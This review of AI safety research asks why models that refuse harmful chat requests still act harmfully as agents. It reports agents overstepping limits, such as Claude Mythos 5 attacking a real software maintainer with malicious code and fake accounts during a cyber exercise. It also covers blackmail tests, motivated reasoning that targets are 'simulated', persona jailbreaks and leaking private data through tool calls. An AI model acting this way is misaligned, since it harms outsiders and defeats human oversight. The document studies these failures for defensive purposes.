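Marks and colleagues give an invented example of how a model could switch characters. One character, Alice, knows about events up to 2025, while another, Bob, knows about them only up to 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, but the system still misleads the user. In the same way, a model might play a cautious adviser in chat and an eager office worker when it has tools.

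One of their own experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences aren't confined to its usual role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water, and had the model continue the message rather than answer it. In its continuations, the coin landed on the probability problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many such examples, the base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability. If trained preferences affect even what the model writes as the user, they may also persist when it takes on a new role.

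### How far models drift from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) represent the Assistant internally. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each role. The Assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average when it plays other roles.

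Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on other identities. When the system prompt described Qwen3 as a debugger, the model normally still called itself Qwen. After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

A role can greatly affect how often a model refuses. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions without a persona, but to 65.3–88.5% when the system prompt assigned one likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist. In another test, a model answered an unrelated question while playing a role, then received a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39–0.52, which account for only 15–27% of the variation. The kind of role also matters. A demon gives more harmful answers than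 an angel, although both are about equally far from the Assistant.

To test whether drift causes harm, Lu and colleagues stopped activations from falling below a set point on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here, h is the model's activation, v is the Assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along that axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 10 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 10. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already 12, h doesn't change. Setting this lower limit cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four ability tests.

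But the same study gives a reason to doubt that ordinary agent work changes the role. Over long conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant role while they helped with coding and writing. They drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Qwen3 began by playing a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several requests for practical explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused to answer a question about a fake passport in half of the runs.

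Most agent work is practical, which should keep a model in its usual role. The blackmail test, with its talk of replacement and betrayal, may be closer to the conversations that cause drift. Lu and colleagues tested only chat, without reasoning or tools, so it is unknown where an agent falls on the axis.

### Changing the name and the stories

Anthropic tested the role view more directly with a honeypot scenario in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when they replaced the name Claude in the scenario with a random name. They think the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and detaches from the character that safety training shaped. However, the rate of misbehavior was still quite high when the scenario kept the name Claude.

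This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of role, because only the name changes. The missing-coverage view can also explain the result. If nearly all the examples of good conduct in training involved an AI called Claude, the model could have linked good conduct to the name, just as it might link refusals to the absence of tools.

The researchers next changed the model's training data about AIs in general. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then on ordinary chat transcripts. Although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations, the model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypot tests than one trained without them. A larger set of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

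Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) about AIs with good "mental health" reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In these stories, the narrator describes how an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

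*Alignment Pretraining* provides a more controlled test. It trained otherwise similar models from scratch on different text about AI, then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
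| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Existing text about AI seems to make models worse, since removing most of it helped. But adding stories about bad AIs had only a small effect, and none on scenarios the stories hadn't covered. After further training, the model trained on these stories even made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Good examples therefore seem to matter much more than bad ones. The tests used small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be a different size in agents.

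A model can also learn about a character without taking on its role. After training on the constitution documents, Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona. But the model may instead be using facts from the documents to answer questions about Claude, and habits from chat training to answer questions about "you". Under either explanation, a model's statements about Claude's values are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent called Alex.

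### System prompts in two tool benchmarks

Companies usually set an agent's role in its system prompt. In the GAP benchmark, Cartagena and Teixeira began every system prompt with the same description of the model's job and tools, and varied only the ending. The neutral version had no further instructions. In the safety version, they told the model to check that each action was authorised and suited to its role, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain any refusal. In the tool-encouraging version, they told it to call the relevant tools before responding, because "it is better to have data and not need it".

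The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety wording | Tool-encouraging wording | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

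The safety wording helped all six models, but GPT-5.2 still made forbidden calls in 27% of runs and DeepSeek in 62%. DeepSeek also made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It used tools less overall, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. No obvious role explains why encouragement would make a model less active.

Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison. The table gives each model's conditioned divergence (unsafe tool use on requests it refused in chat).

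| Model | Neutral | Safety wording | Tool-encouraging wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety wording narrowed the gap for every model but didn't close it. Each model had only 128 harmful requests per condition, and the measure counts only those it refused in chat. Mistral's two-point improvement therefore amounts to about one request, and Gemma's remaining 3% to probably two or three. The chat runs used the same three kinds of system prompt, so the set of requests refused in chat also differs between columns. Tool-encouraging wording widened the gap for only two of the five models.

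These results show that the system prompt strongly affects what models do with tools, as the role view predicts. But the endings contain instructions, and a model can obey an instruction to check for permission without taking on a different role. A better test of this view would change the model's job or backstory while keeping the rules the same.

The experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues comes closer to testing this view. An agent-style system prompt without tools had little effect on refusals, but the models refused less often once they could see tools. Visible tools may suggest the role of an agent more strongly than a description does, but too few examples with tools in safety training could also explain the drop.

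### Believing that it is in a test or a story

A model's role can include beliefs about its situation. For example, it might act as a character in a story, or as an exam candidate who knows the examiners are watching. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found features, or patterns in a model's activations, that switch the model between answering as the Assistant and narrating a story. Changing these features also moved the model between the Assistant and role-play personas, so both switches may rely partly on the same mechanism.

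Marks and colleagues suggest that a model might simulate a whole plot as well as a character. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, for example, a decent man gradually becomes a criminal. If a model treated its context as a similar story, its helpful Assistant could turn bad halfway through, even though nothing in the Assistant's character had indicated that it would.

However, beliefs about tests and stories can have opposite effects. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far less often when it concluded that it was in a test than when it concluded that the situation was real. If a sense of drama causes blackmail, we might expect the reverse, because the model would recognise the scenario as invented. Perhaps a model that suspects a test behaves like a candidate in an exam, while one absorbed in the story plays the desperate AI. But a model can also use the belief that nothing is real as an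 excuse, as when Claude Mythos 5 claimed that the targets of its attacks were simulated. Because role-taking can explain both good and bad conduct, it is a useful explanation only if it predicts which will occur.

### Whether the view can be wrong

The role view and the missing-coverage view overlap because the model fills gaps in its safety training from its pretraining prior, which includes AIs from dramatic stories. Kutasov and colleagues combine the two views. Much of the evidence fits both. For example, the chat advice that nearly eliminated Sonnet 4's misconduct could have filled a gap in training or strengthened the Assistant's character. The two views make different predictions when only the character changes and training stays the same.

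*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this in chat by training models on short stories about people, some helpful and some dismissive. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary chat, the trained models adopted the helpful characters' habit more often. With a system prompt that made them unhelpful and dismissive, they leaned towards the dismissive characters' habit. Resemblance between characters can explain which habit appears, but missing coverage can't, because the training data covered both kinds of character.

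The effect extends to harmful behavior. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. This supports the general idea of roles, but *Story Imprinting* points out that it may conflict with the persona selection model. All the characters were human, and it isn't obvious why a story about a human adviser should change a model's predictions about how an AI assistant behaves.

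*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a prediction that follows from the theory. If a model believes that a well-behaved AI may cheat on its training tasks, learning to cheat shouldn't make its character worse. The study used synthetic documents to teach a model this belief, which held up in debates and against adversarial prompts. The documents still didn't prevent wider misalignment once the model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompts, which presented cheating as acceptable during training, did keep misalignment low. A defender of the theory can say that the belief was too shallow, but then needs a way to measure its depth other than by whether the model behaves well.

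The trading experiments by Baines and colleagues also show that a model can know about a role without acting on it. They trained a Gemma 4 model on documents about the charter and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

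Contradictions within a single run are also hard to explain on this view. A model that refuses in text but makes the forbidden tool call anyway isn't playing one consistent character, unless that character is meant to say one thing and do another. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models write text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affected the process that writes text. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and acknowledge that behaviour alone can't confirm it.

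Marks and colleagues would probably call such a contradiction poor acting. They discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning trace that 3 + 5 = 8 and then began its answer with "No". Their best guess is that the model was trying to play a coherent character and failing. They also attribute strange mistakes, and jailbreaks made of nonsense text, to limits or bugs in the model. Any of these explanations may be right, but no behaviour can count against the theory if all coherent behaviour is attributed to a role and the rest to bugs. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

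Researchers could test the role view by identifying the model's role before looking at its conduct, as Lu and colleagues did in chat. They could measure where an agent lies on the Assistant axis after it has read its prompt but before it calls a tool, and check whether this predicts unsafe calls. They could then hold its activations in the Assistant's normal range. If the model still made just as many unsafe calls, drift from the Assistant, at least as this axis measures it, would not be the cause. None of these studies ran that experiment.

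## Whether the model misses the harm or sees it and acts anyway

A model that refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and gone ahead. In chat, a request for a patient's private record looks like many requests the model has learned to refuse. As a tool call, the same act is a function name, a patient's name and the value "yes", much like any routine query, so the model could easily miss the harm. It could also recognise that the record is private and fetch it anyway, because its training rewarded finishing tasks.

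The remedy depends on whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and acts anyway. If safety training lacked examples with tools, the model may not recognise a harmful call, and training it on such calls should help. If agentic training rewards acting, the model may already recognise the harm, and more practice at spotting it would do little. Developers would then have to change what training rewards or use outside software to block the call. Asking the model whether its action is harmful might also help with monitoring, but only if it recognises the harm.

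### The refusal signal with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues looked for an answer in the internal activations of their five open models. They gave each model harmful and harmless chat requests and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. They then averaged the activations for each kind of request and took the difference:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

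Here, μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives the refusal direction, r, a length of 1. For any prompt with activations h, ⟨h, r⟩ measures how far h lies along r and works as a refusal signal. A model has dozens of layers, each with its own activations, so the researchers used a layer where the two averages were far apart.

The signal was lower with tools than in the matching chat request for four of the five models. It didn't change for Llama 3.1 70B.

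In all five models, a low signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.86. AUC is the share of all pairs of one unsafe run and one safe run in which the unsafe run has the lower signal. For example, if two unsafe runs have signals of 2 and 5, and three safe runs have signals of 4, 7 and 9, the unsafe run has the lower signal in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

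A good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Blatant requests probably produce a strong signal and few unsafe calls, so the AUC could be high even if the signal had no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level while the model had tools:

h ← h + (s − ⟨h, r⟩) r

Here, s is the signal from the matching chat request. If the signal was 9 in chat and 4 with tools, the formula adds 5r. The table shows how many unsafe calls this addition prevented.

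| Model | AUC | Unsafe calls prevented | By making no call | By making a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.81 | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 13% | 9% | 3% |

When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all, which is the right outcome for a harmful request. But the signal seems to control tool use in general. Pushing activations further along r removed nearly all of Mistral's and Llama's unsafe calls, along with 87–90% of their harmless ones. For Mistral, a gentler push cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

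r may also not represent what its name suggests. If it did, removing it from the activations should make refusals in chat rarer. That happened in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen's refusals rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's rose too. Removing r also cut Qwen's unsafe tool calls from 46% to about 24%. Restoring the signal made those calls rarer too, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the activations.

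The result is clearest for Command R. Removing r cut its refusals from 68% to 33%, and it was the only model to pass a standard check that removing r barely changes replies to harmless requests. But restoring the signal prevented only about a third of its unsafe calls (roughly 12 out of 35). A weaker refusal signal is therefore probably part of the reason Command R acts on requests it refuses in chat, but not all of it. It can't be any part of the reason Llama does so, because Llama's signal didn't drop.

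These results don't settle whether the models missed the harm. Because r comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, it could track how harmful a request seems, how inclined the model is to refuse, or both. Gupta and colleagues also computed a direction by comparing harmful requests the models refused with harmful requests they answered. Its cosine similarity to r was 0.69–0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so perceived harm and the inclination to refuse are hard to separate. The tool prompts were also worded differently from the chat prompts, which might have lowered the signal by itself. A better test would use a direction that tracks harm even when the model complies. If that signal stayed high during unsafe tool calls, the model would be detecting the harm and acting anyway.

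### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The best behavioural evidence comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing models on a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project, and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve the code.

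The maintainer didn't accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. In 122 runs of the exercise with several models, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, across 10 runs in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

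Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They started from the harness's summary of the model's earlier work. They first replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. One listed the maintainer as outside the authorised targets, and another warned of consequences for real people.

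Starting from each version of the summary, the researchers let the model continue the task in some runs for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person. Because the weights and the summary were the same in both conditions, this is one of the closest comparisons available between a model answering a question and the same model working as an agent.

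With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm, but its rate of attack didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A run counted as continuing if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action against the maintainer.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, and it is, but the other 22 runs are just as informative. The direct ban stopped most of the attacks, after 16 clarifications had stopped none. Mythos 5 could hold back when the summary told it to, but it mostly failed to conclude from the facts that it should.

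In the replays, the summary's list of next steps still included the attack, so a model that resumed the task was following a plan in its own notes. The experiments on goal drift showed that models can be slow to abandon what they are already doing. A model asked a direct question has no such plan to follow. The gap between the answers and the attacks may therefore come partly from models' tendency to continue a plan, and not only from the change between answering and acting.

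### Bad arguments that the target wasn't real

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often replied that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and gave poor reasons. Most often, it pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and treated it as planted bait, though many real programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an invented world, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. It also argued that no proper exercise would involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which is what the model needed to show.

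Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence to favour the conclusion that lets it finish its task.

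The count is weaker evidence than it looks because the maintainer was real, which made arguments that the maintainer was simulated much more likely to be bad. A model that often reached that wrong conclusion would also produce more bad arguments, whatever its reason for doing so. A fairer test would include cases where the target is simulated but believing so would hinder the task.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, found that the tool results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs, and evidence for a link in only one. So the model's stated beliefs came to match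 its actions, even though the evidence was mostly against them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. In these cases Claude had better grounds for believing it was in a simulation, at least at first, because the prompt described one without internet access, although a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic, too, found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated. In one case, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the reasoning made it look legitimate.

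Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further cases as serious as those four. The replays placed the model in the middle of an attack, so their rates don't measure how often attacks start.

### Other models, and why the newer ones did better

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same comparison on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack under conditions in which they answered that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions, but the others showed at most a slight one.

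The researchers also built 100 new, fully simulated scenarios to test whether models would start such an attack when none was already under way. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts at a security exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its reasoning trace.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
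|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go further. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, in 89% of its runs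 its reasoning included a statement, correct this time, that the tool results were fabricated.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

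AISI's researchers can't rule out that awareness of being tested is the whole explanation, though they don't claim that it is. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. A model with a low attack rate may therefore have learned either to leave strangers alone or to recognize tests.

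Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the new scenarios, but the replays give some reason to be careful about crediting training for this. In the replays, both models often continued an attack when the summary placed them in the middle of one. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the replays counted preparing an attack as enough. Still, a model that had firmly learned not to attack outsiders should have stopped in the replays too. Comparing attack rates only among runs where the model doesn't mention a test would help, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

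### Agents that note a risk and go ahead

In the GAP benchmark, Cartagena and Teixeira looked for the same pattern in reasoning traces. They label a run a risk-acknowledged departure (RAD) if the trace explicitly mentions risk and the model then makes a forbidden call. RAD works only for models that show their reasoning, which in their sample were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It also misses many cases because it relies on ten fixed text patterns.

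A broader keyword search sorted 4,972 unsafe runs by how the model had failed. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs (87%), Claude identified the attack or the risk in its reasoning before going ahead. The same pattern appears in a run the search didn't cover, in which a user asked Claude to play an "evil confidant" that ignores security rules. In its reasoning, Claude called this a jailbreak attempt and resolved not to help get round security. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would decide what the user was allowed to see, and requested four live passwords and keys. Blocking software stopped the requests, but the same calls would have succeeded in other runs of the benchmark, which had no such software.

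In this case, Claude identified the risk in its reasoning but then treated it as something else's responsibility, much as the Qwen3 models abandoned a correct first judgement as they kept reasoning. Claude neither missed the harm nor was indifferent to it. Better recognition wouldn't have helped, because the model needed to learn that it can't assume someone else will catch a bad decision.

In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its written answer but included the real values, such as social security numbers, in its tool call. The redaction suggests that the model recognized the data as private, at least when it wrote to the user.

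The 87% warrants some caution because Claude failed far less often than the other models, so it is a large share of a small number of runs. The search is also crude. Across all the models, it classified 629 of 636 unsafe runs on legal tasks as noticing a risk and proceeding, and Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that ordinary legal words such as "privilege" triggered it.

They also cite ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets and counts how often they break rules to do so. Models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases. That is the highest figure, so other models may have recognised far fewer. The measure relies on a separate evaluation of the actions, so it is closer to AISI's direct questions than to evidence of what the model was considering when it acted.

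### Whether an answer reveals what guided the action

An objection to AISI's comparison is that asking a model whether an action would harm a real person draws its attention to the harm, whereas nothing in a security exercise does so while it is working. On this view, the answers show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, but not that it did so during the attack. The question's wording affected several models' results, which fits this objection.

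The reasoning traces partly show whether a model noticed the harm. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the 100 new scenarios, the range was from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for GPT-6 Astra. In these runs, the model raised the possibility of harm before or during the attack, often while claiming that the targets were simulated or acceptable to attack. But every model that attacked in the replays also did so many times without mentioning harm.

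A model can notice a harm without mentioning it in its reasoning trace. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which models used hints to reach an answer but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases. Even when a model does mention the harm, it may not have affected the model's decision, since much of what a model writes in its trace has little effect on the outcome, as Ri and colleagues found with refusals.

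An inability to recognise harm is the least likely explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. The facts were in its summary, it drew the right conclusion from them when asked, and it attacked anyway. It probably failed to consider the harm in some runs, and in others considered it but found reasons to dismiss it. Inability is much harder to rule out for the small open models that Gupta and colleagues studied, which may well not recognise that a tool call is harmful.

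To separate the two possibilities, the researchers could ask Mythos 5 about the harm in the middle of a run, leave its answer in the context and let it continue. If the attacks mostly stopped, the model had not been considering the harm, and a routine check before any action that affects outsiders would be an easy and effective remedy. If the attacks continued after the model had said they would hurt someone, such a check would achieve little, and developers would have to change how the model acts on what it already knows.

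## Whether every mode must be trained or good principles carry over

A developer who wants one model to behave well everywhere can include every mode in its safety training, or teach it principles in chat and count on them to carry over. Training every mode takes more work and can't cover tools that don't exist yet. With the second approach, the model has to apply what it learned in conversation to other settings, such as working with a patient database.

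### The same standard, not the same output

Under either approach, a consistent model applies the same standard in every mode, even when that requires different responses. Suppose the standard is that nobody sees a record without permission. If the hospital employee asks a chatbot how to look up Anna Berg's record, a warning that access needs approval may be enough, because the employee still has to do the looking up. An agent would open the record itself, so it needs the approval first. Identical responses can even break a standard. A chatbot without tools can truthfully say "I can't open that record," but the same sentence would be false if the model had tools to open it.

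*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that training can't make a model's actions safe, so outside software has to check them. In the paper's account, a model can learn not to write harmful text because the text is harmful in itself, but the harm in an action depends on whether the model had the authority to take it, and the model's input doesn't contain that information. For example, the same database query for Anna Berg's records is routine when made for her doctor and a breach when made for a curious colleague.

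The input often does contain this information, so that claim goes too far. The employee admits to having no approval, and Llama 3.1 70B's instructions included the transfer limit it tried to break. When the input doesn't settle the question, a model can learn to ask. But it can't verify the answer, so the hospital would still need access controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and Lynch and colleagues quote several passages that apply to agents. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude model that sees good reason to depart from its instructions should prefer "the most cautious action available", such as raising concerns or declining to continue, and should not sabotage work or deceive the people in charge. OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant to refuse to help with illicit behaviour but forbids it to pursue extra goals of its own, including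 "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Under either document, an agent that discovers a fraud should therefore stop helping but not act on its own to stop it. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, so outsiders can compare Gemini's modes with one another but not with a stated standard.

### Training with reasoning on and off together

*One Model, Two Modes* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced DuoAlign, the most direct attempt to align two modes at once. Wang and colleagues first compared safety with reasoning on and off in three small hybrid models that read images as well as text. On 384 hard harmful requests, the attack success rate was 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points higher with reasoning on. On an easier set from the same benchmark, the gap was 5.6 to 12 points. Between 24.7% and 30.8% of the hard requests had a safe outcome in one mode and an unsafe one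 in the other, and most of these failed only with reasoning on. An attacker who could choose the mode would have succeeded on 55–60% of the hard requests.

DuoAlign extends GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. For each request, the model writes four answers with reasoning on and four with it off, and a judge model scores them. If the request is harmful, a safe answer gets 0.6 and an unsafe one gets −1. The reasoning trace gets a separate reward. When a harmful trace leads to a safe answer, the answer still gets 0.6 but the trace gets 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so training can discourage the harmful reasoning without discouraging the safe answer. For harmless requests, refusing lowers the reward.

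Each reward then becomes an advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages an answer:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here, r is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward in the same mode, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for all eight answers.

Suppose that all four answers with reasoning on are unsafe and score −1, while all four with reasoning off are safe and score 0.6. The reasoning-on average is also −1, so A is 0 for each of those answers, and the model learns nothing from four failures in a row. DuoAlign therefore adds a cross-mode term, which compares the reasoning-on answers with the reasoning-off average. The average of all eight rewards is −0.2, and each reward is 0.8 away from it, so σ is 0.8 and the term is

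0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1

The update now discourages all four unsafe answers. It doesn't show the model a safe answer with reasoning on, so the model still has to produce one in a later attempt. The term applies only when the average is higher with reasoning off. Another weight, between 0.5 and 0.9, gives more of the update to whichever mode is doing worse.

The table gives the results before and after training. The harmless requests come from a set designed to look suspicious.

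| | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-mode gap, in points | 19.7 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 3.8 | 14.3 → 3.1 |
| Harmful requests with conflicting outcomes | 29.2% → 18.3% | 30.8% → 16.5% | 24.7% → 16.1% |
| Harmful requests handled safely in both modes | 40.5% → 67.6% | 41.3% → 72.8% | 44.5% → 68.8% |
| Harmless requests answered in both modes | 86.5% → 81.6% | 83.9% → 76.3% | 83.0% → 76.6% |

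The gap nearly closed, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by 4.9 to 7.6 points. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the smaller gap, since the models' traces were on average at least as long as before. Conflicting outcomes fell much less than the gap did. Some of the remaining conflicts are probably due to chance, because each model gave only one randomly sampled answer per mode.

A model can also easily get a small gap by refusing everything. TiS, a rival method, cut the 4B model's gap to 1.3 points, smaller than with DuoAlign, but the model then answered only 24.5% of the harmless requests in both modes.

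Wang and colleagues trained several variants of the 4B model to find out which parts of the method mattered. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the last two rows of the table, which is low if either figure is low.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.1 |
| Reasoning on only | 70.2 |
| Both modes, scored separately | 70.6 |
| Both modes, without the cross-mode term | 74.7 |
| Full DuoAlign | 75.2 |

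Training only with reasoning on produced three-quarters of the improvement. Adding training with reasoning off, without linking the two modes, contributed almost nothing more. Most of the rest came from scoring both modes on a common scale and giving the weaker one more weight. The cross-mode term added half a point.

This supports training every mode less strongly than the main result suggests. But the model was less safe with reasoning on, so training that mode alone was bound to remove most of the failures. Safety training that covers only chat covers the mode that is already safer. None of these variants tested that case by training a model only with reasoning off and then testing it with reasoning on. DuoAlign also hasn't been tried with tools, where a judge would have to compare a written refusal with a database query.

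### Training a model to agree with itself

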